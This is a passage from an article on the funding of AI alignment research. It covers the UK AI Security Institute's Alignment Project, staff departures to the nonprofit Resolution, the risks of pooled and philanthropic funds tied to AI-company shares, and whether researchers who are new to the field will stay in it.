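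Resolution is unlikely to hire many of the youngest researchers. It pays well above the usual rates at universities and nonprofits, but wants people who don't need much mentoring. Its founders admit that this could reduce the opportunities for people early in their careers. The field is already short of experienced researchers, and those who move to Resolution may have less time to train others.

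SLES gave its teams more time, but they can't apply to it again either. AI Forge, the newer American program, isn't an obvious replacement, because its projects are short and have to address national security needs.

The departures from AISI may also affect projects that still have money. Each funded team normally has a research sponsor at AISI, and some sponsors may have moved to Resolution. AISI does not seem to have said how many did, or who took over their projects.

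### Why pooled funds are fragile

The NSF needs a new budget from Congress every year. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its grants compete with the department's other plans. A government can also easily end a grant program by keeping its promises to the current winners and not issuing another call.

Running the Alignment Project again would require experts at almost every stage, as well as money. AISI's researchers wrote the questions, sorted the applications, coached the finalists and now follow the winners. If ten sponsors shared the 101 finalists and each worked 160 hours during the four weeks of coaching, each application could get about 16 hours of help. If three sponsors left and weren't replaced, that would fall to about 11 hours, and the other seven would have no time for their own research.

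AISI can't easily outbid other employers for such people. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than private companies. Some presumably accept lower pay because they care about the work, which makes a well-funded nonprofit with the same mission a strong competitor. SLES was less exposed to this problem because the NSF borrows most of its reviewers from universities.

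A fund with many backers also has to persuade them to contribute again. If each of the Alignment Project's 16 backers had a 90% chance of returning, independently of the others, the chance of all 16 returning would be 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. The fund doesn't need all of them, and on average about 14 would return. That makes it less vulnerable to losing a backer than SLES, which had only one outside source of money. But all 16 backers depend on AISI to run the competition, and none has publicly offered to take over that role.

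The backers' decisions may not be independent, either, because several of them are AI companies and some of the others may have money invested in AI. Large donors outside the fund may also have such investments. Chen suspects this of Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports much of Coefficient Giving's work. Resolution thinks a lot of philanthropic money may soon reach the field through the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, and after Anthropic sells shares to the public. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for more money, but is unsure how much will come or when.

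When share prices fall, a foundation's new grants can fall by a much larger percentage than its wealth. For example, a foundation might have $10 billion, including $6 billion in AI companies, and give away 5% of its wealth each year, or $500 million. If it has already promised $300 million of that to existing projects, it has $200 million for new ones. If the AI shares then lose half their value, the foundation has $7 billion and can give $350 million, which leaves $50 million for new projects. A 30% fall in its wealth has then cut its new grants by 75%.

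A joint fund seeking a second round is asking for this kind of new money. Companies might cut their contributions at the same time, leaving governments to fill the gap.

If share prices fall because AI has stopped improving, alignment research may also become less urgent. But they could also fall because competition has made AI cheap, even as the systems keep getting more powerful. Donors would then have less to give when the work was most needed.

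Donations linked to AI companies could also be awkward for Resolution. Its founders chose not to join a company partly because they "might need to yell" if they find that alignment is harder than hoped. A donor with shares in Anthropic might welcome that warning, but could lose a lot of money if governments acted on it.

### What a single round can still achieve

A fund that runs only once can still bring people into a field. The Alignment Project's call for applications invited newcomers to alignment, and the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris were among the winners. Their paper on incentives for AI systems is public, so other economists can build on it whether or not the fund runs again.

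This is good evidence that the money reached people from other fields, but it is too early to know whether they will stay in alignment. In medicine, many scientists returned to their main interests when targeted grants ended. Even so, a low rate of staying could be valuable. If 30 of the 60 teams were new to alignment and six of them continued for five years after their grants, the field would gain 30 extra team-years of work.

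Those years would need funding, which has become easier for some researchers to find. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The decision came 12 days after their first conversation. A mathematician who discovered alignment through AISI's questions might now be able to work there.

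Theorists with tenure may not need another grant, since they can keep working on a good problem between classes. But an experimental team that needs GPUs and two postdoctoral researchers can't continue for long without one, however interested its members have become.
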